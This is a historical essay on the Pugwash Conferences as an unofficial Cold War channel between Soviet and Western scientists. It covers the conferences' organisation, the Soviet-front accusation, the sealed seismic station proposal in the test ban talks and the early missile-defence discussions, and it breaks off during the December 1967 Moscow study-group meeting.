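# The Pugwash Conferences as an unofficial channel between Soviet and Western scientists in the Cold War

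## How the meetings were set up and run, 1955–1960

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are a series of private international meetings, begun in 1957, at which scientists discuss nuclear weapons and other threats to peace. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where the first one took place. "Pugwash" can mean either the meetings or the network of scientists and national groups behind them. During the Cold War, Soviet and Western scientists met regularly at the conferences to talk off the record about disarmament. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the Polish-born British physicist who was its secretary general from 1959 to 1973.

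Meetings like these are now called track-two diplomacy, meaning policy talks between people from rival countries who do not speak for their governments. Official diplomacy is track one. Because track-two participants cannot commit their governments, they can try out ideas that a negotiator could not safely raise, then take the results home to someone with the power to act. A back channel has a narrower purpose, which is to pass messages privately between governments outside official diplomacy. Pugwash began as an attempt at track-two diplomacy, and governments later found that it could also serve as a back channel.

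Pugwash's influence is hard to establish. Participants have made large claims for it, but few records are available to check them against. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, note that the leaders preferred to handle sensitive business in person or by telephone, that their committee's minutes often just list agenda items, and that many government files on nuclear policy remain classified.

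### From the manifesto to the first meeting

On 9 July 1955 the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read out the Russell–Einstein Manifesto at a press conference in London. It warned that the hydrogen bomb threatened human survival, and it called on scientists to meet and discuss what to do. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who had signed shortly before his death that April. Only one, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from a communist country. Russell had sent a draft to one Soviet scientist, the physicist Dmitrii Skobeltsyn. According to *Party, Peers, Publicity* (Lüscher 2020), Skobeltsyn sent a cautiously favourable reply, which the Communist Party leadership had approved, but asked for a meeting to edit the text. No meeting took place before publication, and Skobeltsyn did not sign.

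Soviet and Western scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss security. Rotblat (2001) recalled in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that they had hardly any relations under Stalin, who died in March 1953. The thaw after his death brought a few openings, including joint preparations for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 and a large conference in Geneva in 1955 on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. These dealt with earth science and reactors. Diplomats at the United Nations handled disarmament, and their talks were making little progress.

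Lüscher found that a four-man Soviet delegation came to London in August 1955 to discuss the manifesto at a conference under the auspices of a parliamentarians' association. Aleksandr Topchiev, a chemist and senior official of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led the delegation. Rotblat therefore slightly overstates the case when he describes the first Pugwash conference, in 1957, as the first time that eminent scientists from East and West met to discuss such sensitive questions. It was, however, the start of the first such contact to become regular.

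The organisers had wanted to meet in New Delhi, but the Suez crisis of 1956 prevented this. They then turned to Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Cleveland, who had offered within days of the manifesto to pay for a conference if it took place at his house in Pugwash. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met there in July 1957. About 70 per cent were physicists, and several had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Rotblat recalled that the organisers had thought the meeting would probably break up in disagreement, but it ended with a unanimous decision to hold more meetings.

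### What happened at a conference

The Continuing Committee, a small East–West group, ran Pugwash, arranged further meetings and chose whom to invite. It first met in December 1957 with five members: Russell, Rotblat and the physicist Cecil Powell from Britain, Skobeltsyn from the Soviet Union, and Eugene Rabinowitch, an American biophysicist who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. In 1958 it grew to nine, three from each nuclear power. Pugwash had no written constitution and no members. Anyone who had attended a conference counted as a "Pugwashite", but one invitation did not guarantee another.

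The committee first drew up an invitation list, largely from personal recommendations. Participants came as individuals and in principle did not represent a government, a university or an academy, so their remarks bound no one else. They wrote papers, which the organisers circulated in advance to leave the sessions free for debate. They then spent three to five days in a good hotel, discussing the papers in plenary sessions much as they would at a physics conference.

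The committee put most weight on non-attribution, now usually called the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Being quoted by name in a newspaper could have been very damaging for a Soviet physicist thinking aloud about inspection, or for an American with a security clearance. Kraft and Sachse describe how the committee also set aside small private rooms for impromptu meetings and filled the evenings with banquets, concerts, picnics and walks, all of which gave people reasons to talk in pairs. From 1961 working groups became a routine part of the programme and allowed more detailed work than was possible in a plenary.

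Pugwash worked mostly in private, but it shared some of its discussions and conclusions with outsiders. After the third conference, in the Austrian resort of Kitzbühel in September 1958, the participants moved to Vienna, where nearly 10,000 people came to hear speeches by Russell and others. The participants issued the Vienna Declaration there, a six-page statement on ending war and the arms race, the hazards of bomb tests and the responsibilities of scientists. The *Bulletin* printed it that November. At the fourth conference, in Baden near Vienna in 1959, the leaders answered persistent reporters with the phrase "private but not secret". The press stayed outside, but the proceedings went to all Pugwashites and to heads of state.

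The two styles of meeting served different purposes and interfered with each other. Sachse (2020), in *Patronage Impossible*, traces the argument through the committee's papers. At its first meeting the committee had aimed to influence governments, link scientists with one another, and educate the public. By May 1959 Rabinowitch was telling Rotblat that rousing scientists and the public didn't depend on Pugwash seeming respectable, but that an indirect channel between governments needed the trust of the "establishments". Rabinowitch cared more about the channel. Most Soviet scientists who answered a large survey preferred big open meetings, as did their political leaders. Western respondents leaned towards small ones, and their preference prevailed. In the summer of 1960 the committee postponed the next public conference until 1962.

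The Vienna Declaration also argued that such meetings should work because scientists of different nations easily find common ground, whatever their politics. Rotblat still believed something like this in 2001, and credited the success of the first meeting to the scientific habit of looking at facts without prejudice. Kraft and Sachse call the idea an indispensable myth. They write that national posturing went on at every stage and worsened in moments of crisis. But the belief in a community of scientists gave people a reason to come, and perhaps to stay when the sessions went badly.

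### Two routes home

Discussions at a conference could affect policy only if someone reported them to a person in power, and the Soviet and Western participants were in very different positions to do so.

The Soviet state organised its side of the channel. The Presidium of the party's Central Committee, the highest political body in the country, approved each member of the delegation to the first conference. Before the second, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in spring 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives. Among other things, they were to mobilise scientists for a ban on nuclear weapons and remind their audience of Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union had launched the previous October. The delegates also reported back afterwards. Lüscher, who worked in the archive of the Academy of Sciences, quotes from Topchiev's account of the 1957 meeting. Topchiev mentioned fierce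 political disagreements with the Americans without going into them, and stressed that scientists of different convictions could find a common language. Lüscher attributes this to Topchiev's need to show his superiors that the delegation had conceded nothing and was worth sending again. Such reports are therefore good evidence of what officials in Moscow were told, but rather weaker evidence of what people said at the meetings.

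One case can be followed nearly the whole way. At Lac Beauport the Hungarian-born American physicist Leo Szilard suggested that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists should hold unofficial talks on disarmament. Topchiev liked the idea. In June 1958 he put it to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, with the support of Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet atomic programme, and Efim Slavskii, the minister in charge of it. They attached a memorandum that called for a relaxation of East–West relations in general. On 17 June the Presidium agreed and told them to prepare the visit. So a suggestion by a private American citizen, with no standing in his own government's arms policy, had reached the top of the Soviet state and won approval there in about three months. The talks did not take place that year, though, and the idea had to wait until 1960 for a better reception. (A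 private US–Soviet study group grew out of Pugwash later in the decade.)

The Western founders had nothing comparable. Rotblat and Rabinowitch worked in radiation biology and biophysics, far from weapons research, and officials in London and Washington regarded them with suspicion. They could publish what they liked, but to get a hearing inside government they depended on colleagues who had worked more closely with it. In 1959 Rabinowitch therefore wanted to recruit men such as Edward Bullard, who had led a British delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, and Amrom Katz, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He told Rotblat bluntly that the private meetings could do without campaigners like the American chemist Linus Pauling and Powell, who sat on the committee.

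The political scientist Matthew Evangelista calls this imbalance the "paradox of state strength", a concept Kraft and Sachse apply to Pugwash as a whole. In a centralised dictatorship, very few people make the decisions, and outsiders can hardly reach them. But someone they trust can take an idea straight to them, and if they accept it, there is no legislature, free press or rival lobby to win over afterwards. In the United States, an outsider can speak to almost anyone and still change nothing, because even a persuaded president needs the support of the military, the weapons laboratories and the Senate. Szilard's proposal fits this pattern up to the Presidium's approval. However, the paradox concerns access, and Soviet leaders who could hear directly from their scientists were equally free to ignore them.

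### Was Pugwash a Soviet front?

State control made the Soviet scientists useful contacts. It also led to the main charge against Pugwash, that Moscow was using it as a front, an organisation that appeared independent but served Soviet policy. Critics could make this charge without believing that Western scientists were disloyal. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) reports that some hostile writers portrayed scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, while others portrayed them as a direct threat to Western democracy.

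Much in the archives supports the suspicion. Only three of the four members of the 1957 Soviet delegation were scientists. The fourth, Vladimir Pavlichenko, was officially Topchiev's translator and aide, but Lüscher identifies him as the man who monitored the meeting for the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. He continued to attend conferences and committee meetings, and his presence affected what his colleagues felt able to say. The party also wanted publicity. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed to exploit the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests, and the Central Committee ordered a press campaign about Pugwash and a mass meeting of scientists in Moscow. The meeting was held within about a month, and more than 2,000 attended. The directives for Kitzbühel instructed delegates to condemn American and British actions in the Middle East and to make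 propaganda for Soviet science.

The accusation that Soviet delegates used Pugwash for propaganda persisted throughout the Cold War, and a report to the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives repeated it in 1980. In his 1998 Bertrand Russell Peace Lecture, Rotblat said that Moscow had obviously sent a few people to push the party line, but that the majority were genuine scientists and behaved as such. In his 2001 memoir he named some of them, including the physicists Lev Artsimovich, Igor Tamm and Peter Kapitza, and said they spoke their minds whether or not they agreed with official policy. Victor Weisskopf, an American physicist who was also at the first conference, wrote in his memoirs, which Lüscher cites, that Soviet delegates always stood for their government's positions. Both men were recalling events from decades before, and Rotblat had an organisation to defend.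 The written directives fit Weisskopf's account better, but they don't show what delegates said informally between sessions.

On this evidence, the accusation that Moscow sent delegates with instructions to advance Soviet positions is correct. The broader accusation, that Pugwash was a Soviet instrument, looks much weaker. The initiative came from Russell, a convinced anti-communist. Western scientists always held most of the seats on the early Continuing Committee, and they were wary of being seen as a Soviet instrument. They were careful even with the word "peace", because in the West it sounded like Soviet propaganda. Eric Burhop, a British physicist who had helped to found Pugwash, stepped back because he feared his left-wing politics would damage it.

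Rotblat also recalls that in 1960 Topchiev formally asked the committee to send delegates to a Soviet-sponsored disarmament congress in Moscow. Rotblat opposed the request because he saw the congress as obvious propaganda, and the committee declined. Afterwards, he writes, Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for defeating the proposal, because Pugwash would be of no use if the West stopped believing in it. We have only Rotblat's word for the conversation, but it is consistent with Topchiev's papers. Lüscher found in them a loyal party man who was also loyal to his foreign colleagues and worked hard to reconcile the two loyalties.

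### The break with Eaton

For the American organisers, the most pressing part of the problem was their own benefactor, Eaton. He paid the full cost of the first two conferences and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that American participants raised for travel to the third. His office also did administrative work. At Lac Beauport, his assistant Betty Royon and a colleague of Rotblat's processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and proceedings. Eaton's staff played no part at Baden, and Rotblat blamed the poor results there on bad organisation.

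But Eaton was also a friend of Khrushchev's and liked to say so in public. On American television in May 1958, he said that surveillance of citizens by the FBI and other agencies was worse than Hitler's. In May 1960 a summit of the four nuclear powers in Paris collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane. On his way out of the city, Khrushchev chatted with Eaton for twenty minutes in front of the cameras. Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize that summer. He also ran a separate series of conferences at his house in Pugwash, and newspapers seldom distinguished them from the scientists' meetings, so readers could reasonably have concluded that a friend of Khrushchev's ran both.

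The break with Eaton came on 13 September 1960, when a news agency quoted him as saying that "his" Pugwash scientists would meet next in Moscow. Rabinowitch and the other two American members of the Continuing Committee, Harrison Brown and Bentley Glass, replied with a letter in the October *Bulletin*. Eaton had not initiated the conferences, they wrote, and had never determined their content. In future he could attend only as a guest, and Pugwash would take no more of his money. Sachse shows that Topchiev and Skobeltsyn had been much less worried, because they had no troublesome press at home, and went along mainly because they wanted influential Americans to come. To loosen Eaton's grip, the committee had also decided to replace Royon as conference secretary in Moscow, and Pavlichenko took her place.

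### Moscow, 1960

The Moscow conference was due to meet in April 1960. The committee postponed it to September because too few Americans with good government connections had accepted, then postponed it again because several who had accepted withdrew during the presidential election campaign. At an emergency committee meeting in London on 10 September, Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explained to a baffled Topchiev that American scientists feared attacks at home if they went. Wiesner added that he and his colleagues had worked for two years to win their government's support for Pugwash and now seemed close to getting it. Topchiev accepted the American terms, which were a private meeting and no publicity without the committee's consent.

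The conference finally opened at the end of November, about three weeks after John F. Kennedy won the election. Wiesner and the economist Walt Rostow both attended, and both were soon advising the new president. Sachse writes that the two men established the first contact between the future administration and the Soviet government, and that they did so before the election. If the contact happened at the conference, that date must be wrong, because the conference fell between the election and Kennedy's inauguration. Sachse also traces several relationships to Moscow and the conferences after it, including the one between Wiesner and Evgenii Fedorov, who had led the Soviet experts at technical talks on a nuclear test ban in Geneva in 1958.

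It is much less clear what the Americans and the Soviet officials said to each other. Sachse relies mainly on the committee's papers, which show who should come and who should keep quiet, and her account of the conference gives names but no conversations. Kraft and Sachse list the content of such encounters among the priorities for future research. Moscow is documented to have brought well-placed people together, but the claim that it changed anyone's mind is so far an inference.

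Kraft and Sachse regard the Moscow conference as the turning point after which officials in Washington and London, though still suspicious, began to see a possible use for Pugwash and to send people of their own. More American government advisers, including the physicists Hans Bethe and Isidor Rabi and the chemist George Kistiakowsky, came to the conferences of the next two years. The British government had at first dismissed the meetings as communist front gatherings, but for Moscow it asked John Cockcroft, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, to assemble a team that was scientifically strong and politically reliable. The Foreign Office then backed the two British conferences of 1962 while trying to influence who went and what they said. Rotblat had spent three years resisting Soviet attempts to use Pugwash, and he now had to guard against Western ones too.

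## The test ban and the sealed seismic stations, 1960–1963

The claim that Pugwash helped bring about the first nuclear arms treaty rests largely on one proposal, which scientists discussed at the British conferences of 1962. They suggested using sealed automatic instruments to police a ban on underground tests. Khrushchev took up the idea within three weeks and put it to Kennedy. But the treaty that followed in August 1963 left underground tests legal, so the instruments were unnecessary.

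### The dispute over inspection

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that other countries can detect. The main evidence of an underground explosion is a tremor, and a small explosion can look very much like one of the many small earthquakes that occurred in the Soviet Union each year.

Scientists from both sides met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study how to detect nuclear tests. They recommended a network of 170 control posts able to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons (the force of 5,000 tons of TNT), according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), which introduces a collection of declassified American documents. They did not make clear who would staff the posts or how to decide whether a tremor justified an on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors would visit the place where it had occurred.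 The three nuclear powers then stopped testing and began to negotiate.

The technical agreement soon broke down. American analysts concluded from new test data that explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, argued that a country could also cheat by muffling an underground explosion. The Soviet side challenged the new data and was right on one important point, that the US Air Force had overestimated how many small earthquakes the Soviet Union has. Because the work was secret, the error did not become known for years. Meanwhile, according to Physics Today, the scientists interpreted the evidence along national lines. The Americans stressed the limits of any monitoring system, while their Soviet colleagues used the same data to defend their government's view that monitoring would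 work.

Official delegates had little freedom to depart from their governments' positions. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, describe a May 1960 meeting on seismic research in Geneva, where the Soviet scientist Y. V. Riznichenko presented a programme that seemed to include nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Two days later a colleague announced that there would be none. After the Paris summit collapsed, a Soviet diplomat said his country saw no need for any of the research, which embarrassed the Soviet scientists who had been planning it.

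By 1962 the Soviet position was that each country's own instruments were enough to monitor a test ban. According to the records of the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), a Soviet delegate pointed out that stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan had recorded an American underground test in New Mexico. The delegate argued that if national stations could record a test, they could "consequently" identify it, but the Americans disputed that inference.

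The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of a sample of the tremors that might have been nuclear tests, and it haggled with the Soviet Union over how many visits to allow each year. According to a chronology in TIME, the United States asked for 20 in August 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in November 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies". In the autumn of 1962 the Americans came down to between eight and ten. Khrushchev again offered two or three that December, and he went no higher after the Americans came down to seven in February 1963.

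The charge of spying had some basis. Burr and Montford show that Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of getting "qualified observers" into a closed society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. Better seismology could reduce the number of doubtful tremors, but it couldn't remove the Soviet objection to admitting inspectors.

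### How a sealed station would work

A sealed seismic station, then called a "black box", is a tamper-proof automatic instrument for recording ground tremors. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), from the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter, describes the version that witnesses explained to Congress that March. The instruments would sit in large underground vaults, sealed between visits by staff of an international commission. The host country would not have foreigners living at the station, and other countries could be more confident that nobody had altered the recordings.

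The stations needed to be inside the Soviet Union, close to its earthquakes, because background noise can hide the first movement of the ground at a distance. That movement is the most useful clue for telling an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others.

The sealed stations would not have identified every tremor. The witnesses estimated that the Soviet Union had about 170 shallow earthquakes above magnitude 4.0 each year. Instruments outside the country could definitely identify 20 of them as earthquakes and would give some evidence on another 75, leaving 75 unidentified. Sealed stations would improve identification by 15 to 60 per cent. If they resolved that share of the 75 unidentified tremors, 30 to 64 a year would still be in doubt. The stations could therefore supply trustworthy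 recordings from Soviet territory without a resident foreign staff, but the two governments would still have to agree on inspections.

### Cambridge and London

The ninth Pugwash conference met at Caius College, Cambridge, from 25 to 30 August 1962. About 50 participants discussed a single subject, disarmament and world security. The tenth opened at a London hotel a few days later, with about 200 participants and a much wider programme. It was the large conference that the Continuing Committee had put off in 1960.

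The physicist Freeman Dyson attended both the small Cambridge conference and the larger one in London. In *Pugwash 1962*, he reported that everyone who had been to both thought Cambridge pleasanter and much more useful (Dyson, 1962). He added that London served a purpose because it allowed a large group to take formal responsibility for Pugwash. The participants there elected a Continuing Committee from a wider range of countries and instructed it to organise only small, specialised meetings for the next four or five years.

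*Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (Brennan, 1963), written for a small circle of readers, shows that good conversations were still possible in London. Brennan, an American strategist at the Hudson Institute, had told several Soviet participants about a lock that would prevent soldiers from using a nuclear weapon in their possession until a distant headquarters sent the combination. Three of them showed little interest. Midway through the London conference he tried the physicist Lev Artsimovich, who objected within a minute that the headquarters would become an attractive target. Artsimovich left with Brennan's sketch in his pocket. Brennan wrote his notes straight after the conference, so they are better evidence of what people discussed than memoirs written decades later, though he could not know what Artsimovich did with the sketch.

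The notes also show how much the US government's attitude had changed since 1960. Someone in the office of the Secretary of Defense airmailed London copies of a recent speech on arms control by the deputy secretary, Roswell Gilpatric. Brennan and a colleague gave them to most of the Soviet participants who spoke English.

Brennan reported only on his own conversations and did not mention the seismic stations. The leaders' letters outline that proposal. Unmanned stations would record underground tremors to help distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Soviet and American participants approved of the idea, and some of the Americans signed a statement about it.

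### From the conference to the two leaders

On 28 September 1962, three weeks after the London conference, Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether he had noticed a suggestion made there by the British scientists Bullard and William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb (*Khrushchev to Kennedy*, 1962). Khrushchev called it "mechanical control without men" and said he could accept it. He offered two or three seismic stations on the territory of each nuclear power, in the areas with the most frequent earthquakes, and others near the borders, but no on-site inspections. Since American and Soviet scientists already agreed, he wrote, the governments ought to be able to move quickly.

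Khrushchev himself named the conference in a private letter written soon afterwards, which is unusually good evidence that a Pugwash discussion reached the Soviet leader. The proposal for automatic stations was also discussed in Washington. The Presidential Recordings Digital Edition's *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962* records Kennedy reading the letter aloud to his advisers. He saw little advantage in Khrushchev's accompanying proposal for an unpoliced five-year halt to underground tests. Llewellyn Thompson, until recently the American ambassador in Moscow, wondered whether the automatic stations might make a difference.

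Kennedy replied on 8 October, in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*, that the Pugwash suggestions deserved intensive development. But his scientists wanted many more than two or three stations and some on-site inspections, because the recordings would not always show what had caused a tremor.

The Cuban missile crisis then intervened. Khrushchev and Kennedy ended it on 28 October with letters quoted in the *Editorial Note* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. Khrushchev wanted to continue discussing a ban on nuclear weapons, and Kennedy listed a test ban among his priorities. On 10 December, according to Jacobson and Stein, the Soviet Union named its proposed sites for the stations. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy again and accepted two or three inspections a year. The same day, the British minister Joseph Godber said in answer to a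 question in the House of Commons that the stations could help with detection and, if well sited, to some degree with identification, but that some on-site inspection would still be necessary (Hansard, 1962).

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied for the Americans on 28 December. He welcomed Khrushchev's acceptance of inspections but objected to the three sites proposed for the stations. All three lay outside the areas of highest seismicity, so the stations would detect tremors well but be much less useful for identifying earthquakes. He wanted several stations near Kamchatka and several near Tashkent, with periodic visits from American or international observers who would check the readings against portable instruments. Khrushchev agreed on 7 January 1963 to move two of his three stations. In the talks that followed, the Americans reportedly asked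 for at least seven to ten. Soviet representatives then hinted that they disliked "complicated" supervision, and the negotiators were now arguing about visits to stations first proposed as a form of control without people.

The number of inspections was a bigger obstacle, and a misunderstanding made it worse. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told Soviet deputy foreign minister Vasily Kuznetsov that the United States might accept two to four. Dean told Kennedy that he had mentioned only eight to ten. In a cable published by the Office of the Historian as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, Dean recalled that it was Kuznetsov who had asked about two or three inspections. Khrushchev may have thought that he was meeting an American offer.

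In February 1963 the Americans reduced the number of inspections they were asking for to seven, but the Soviet Union did not change its position. The F.A.S. Newsletter links the American reduction to better detection and lower estimates of the number of Soviet earthquakes, both largely the work of the US government's own research programme. Burr and Montford write that Kennedy would have considered six or even five inspections if the two sides could agree on how they would work.

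### Whose proposal was it?

Khrushchev had cited the American scientists' approval as an argument for a quick agreement. Kennedy replied that the signers had spoken only for themselves, that none had discussed the matter with responsible officials, and that none was a seismologist. Since Pugwash participants did not commit their governments, Kennedy could set their statement aside.

He also disagreed with Khrushchev about where the idea had come from. In October he had written of Bullard and Penney's suggestions, as Khrushchev had. In December, less than four months after the conference, he denied that it was a British proposal and said it had reached him as a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed. British Pugwash now credits American and Russian scientists with the idea. Bullard, Penney and Riznichenko were all at Cambridge, and the idea may well have passed through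 several hands before anyone signed a statement.

A quarrel in the *New York Times* ran into the same difficulty. Russell mentioned the black-box scheme in a letter to the newspaper in late 1962. Henry Kissinger, a Harvard professor who had attended the Cambridge conference and later took part in a Pugwash channel on Vietnam, challenged him in a reply. BRACERS (2014), the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, summarises the letter that Rotblat then wrote to the editor, probably around the beginning of December. Rotblat called it "a straightforward matter of checking records" and said that Russell was correct. He also promised to follow the agreed procedure for public comment on the conferences.

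Rotblat had the records and could easily check them, but the newspaper's readers could not, and non-attribution limited what he could tell them. They had to decide whether to believe him, Russell or Kissinger, all of whom had some connection with the meetings. Because of confidentiality, Pugwash had little evidence to show anyone who doubted its part in the proposal.

### The treaty of August 1963

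British Pugwash claims that the 1962 meeting and the international discussions that followed influenced the signing of the test ban treaty, which it misdates to October 1963. The three powers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow on 5 August, and the United States completed ratification that October. The treaty bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Countries could verify those bans with their own instruments, so the treaty created no international control system.

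The terms of the partial test ban did not come from Pugwash. The United States had suggested a partial ban as early as April 1959, and Jacobson and Stein report that the Western powers put forward a draft treaty for one on 27 August 1962. This was the third day of the Cambridge conference, and the London meeting had not yet begun. Khrushchev held up a partial ban by refusing to sign one without a halt to underground tests, a condition he didn't drop until the late spring of 1963.

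In defence of Pugwash, one can plausibly argue from the letters that the stations gave the two leaders something hopeful to write about. It is harder to argue that they helped bring Khrushchev back to accepting inspections in principle, because he said he was accepting them solely to remove the remaining differences, and he seems to have believed that the Americans would settle for his number. The discussions also left little goodwill. After they failed, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspection were government employees trying to get spies into the Soviet Union.

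Other explanations fit the timing better. Burr and Montford stress public fear of radioactive fallout and the shock of the Cuban crisis. Kennedy also hoped a ban would slow the spread of nuclear weapons, above all to China, and his envoy Averell Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted to use it to isolate the Chinese. In Burr and Montford's account, secret messages between Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, broke the deadlock, and Kennedy's conciliatory speech at American University in Washington followed in June 1963.

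Norman Cousins, editor of the American magazine *Saturday Review*, acted as a private courier, visiting Khrushchev in December 1962 and again in April 1963. On the second visit he brought Kennedy's assurance that the confusion over inspection numbers had been an honest misunderstanding, and on his return he urged the president to make a fresh approach to the Soviet Union. Cousins has a better claim than Pugwash to have influenced the treaty, since he spoke to both leaders in person during the months before Khrushchev changed his mind. But much of what we know about those conversations comes from Cousins, and he was one of several people pressing Kennedy to make such an approach.

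No comprehensive ban followed, although the stations might have helped to police one. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and underground testing became routine.

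## Missile defence, Vietnam and the private US–Soviet study group, 1964–1972

Pugwash's best claim to have changed policy concerns missile defence. In the early 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union were developing anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are built to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. American scientists used Pugwash to argue that neither country should deploy them. In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which severely restricted these weapons. Pugwash (1976) listed its work on the treaty among its contributions to arms control. But historians have no evidence comparable to Khrushchev's letter about the seismic stations to show that the scientists' argument reached a Soviet leader and persuaded him.

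### The strategic stability argument

The strategic stability argument is that missile defences speed up the arms race and give an advantage to whichever side strikes first in a crisis. The next two examples use invented numbers.

Suppose country A has 400 warheads and believes that all 400 must get through to deter country B. If B builds a defence that stops half of them, A builds another 400, so that 400 of its 800 warheads would still get through. B has paid for a defence and gained nothing. B may even be worse off, because A had to assume that the defence would work. If it actually stops only one warhead in ten, 720 will get through. In general, a defence that stops a fraction *p* of the warheads leads the other side to multiply its arsenal by 1/(1 − *p*), doubling it if the defence stops half and quadrupling it if the defence stops three quarters. This half of the argument depends on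 warheads being cheaper than the means of stopping them.

A missile defence can also give both sides a reason to strike first in a crisis. Suppose country A has 1,000 warheads and country B's defence can destroy 100 before it runs out of interceptors. Against a full attack the defence is almost useless, because 900 warheads get through. But if B strikes first and destroys 900 of A's warheads on the ground, A has only 100 left for its reply, and the defence might stop them all. A can work this out too, so it has a reason to fire before it loses its weapons. The danger is smaller if A keeps many of its warheads where B can't hit them, for example on submarines.

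The argument began outside Pugwash. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, quotes Wiesner as recalling that his work on the Gaither study, a 1957 review of American defences, had convinced him that nothing could really protect the population in a global nuclear war. Not every American strategist accepted the argument. Brennan, who had tried to interest Artsimovich in weapon locks in 1962, later became a prominent supporter of missile defence.

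### Udaipur and Millionshchikov's change of mind

The American physicist Murray Gell-Mann recalled in an interview that at the January 1964 Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, he presented a paper on the dangers of putting missile defences around large cities. His co-authors were Carl Kaysen, who had just left the White House national security staff, and Jack Ruina, who had run the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency. As a courtesy, they showed the paper to the Soviet delegation before circulating it to everyone else.

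Mikhail Millionshchikov, a mechanical engineer and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, led that delegation. He was deeply sceptical, but by the end of 1964, after further private meetings with American scientists, he seemed more sympathetic. Much of the evidence for this change comes from Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces*. Two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after the change thought the private meetings had persuaded him. Von Hippel (1989), in *Arms Control Physics*, adds that Millionshchikov and Artsimovich then helped to persuade their government. The usual account therefore dates Millionshchikov's change of mind to 1964.

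This account relies heavily on the recollections of Americans, who had reason to be pleased with the result. A record of what Millionshchikov told them in December 1967 complicates it. He was speaking at a meeting of the private US–Soviet study group, which had become the main forum for detailed talks on the subject.

### The study group

Kubbig (1998), in *Kommunikatoren im Kalten Krieg*, traces the study group to a proposal at the Moscow conference of 1960, two years after Szilard had suggested something similar. *RG XXI-B*, an American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide to the group's papers, describes two early attempts to organise it, under Richard Leghorn in 1961 and Brennan in 1962. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, took over in 1963, and the Ford Foundation agreed to fund it. The group's official American name was the Committee on International Studies of Arms Control, but its members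 usually called it the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, or SADS. Millionshchikov secured the cooperation of the Soviet Academy.

The study group held its first joint meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 7 to 20 June 1964. The participants talked off the record about international tension, the spread of nuclear weapons and missile defence. Unlike the Pugwash conferences, the group included only two countries, and it had a short agenda and time to return to disagreements.

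The Academy's history dates a second meeting, in Moscow, to 29 March 1965, but this is doubtful because the same source lists a session on 25 April to prepare for it. Contact then declined, and Soviet and American scientists relied mostly on the Pugwash conferences. The group met again in Moscow in December 1967 and October 1969, in Cambridge in September 1970, and in Moscow in July 1972, after the treaty. Its last meeting was in 1975.

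The group was private, but both governments knew what it was doing. In October 1967 Doty wrote to Robert McNamara, the US secretary of defense, that Millionshchikov might have received clearance from the Soviet leadership to resume discussions of the arms race (Doty, 1967). Doty had been invited to Moscow in December, possibly to prepare for a larger meeting the following June, and had heard that the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, had approved the idea. On 5 December members of the American group discussed the trip with officials from the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all of them thought the most useful result would be to bring the Soviet Union into official talks.

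### Moscow, December 1967

Seven Americans and ten Soviet participants met at the House of Scientists from 28 to 30 December. The Americans included Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Kissinger. Other Soviet officials listened from the back row. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies several of them, including Colonel General Anatoly Gryzlov, who handled arms control for the General Staff; Mikhail Shelepin of the Foreign Ministry; V. M. Karetnikov of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production; and Stepan Korneev, a KGB colonel who worked at the Academy. It also identifies a man named Sokolov as the first deputy defence minister, although the meeting's own list gives only his surname, which is very common. Aleksandr Shchukin, a deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, sat at the table and took part.

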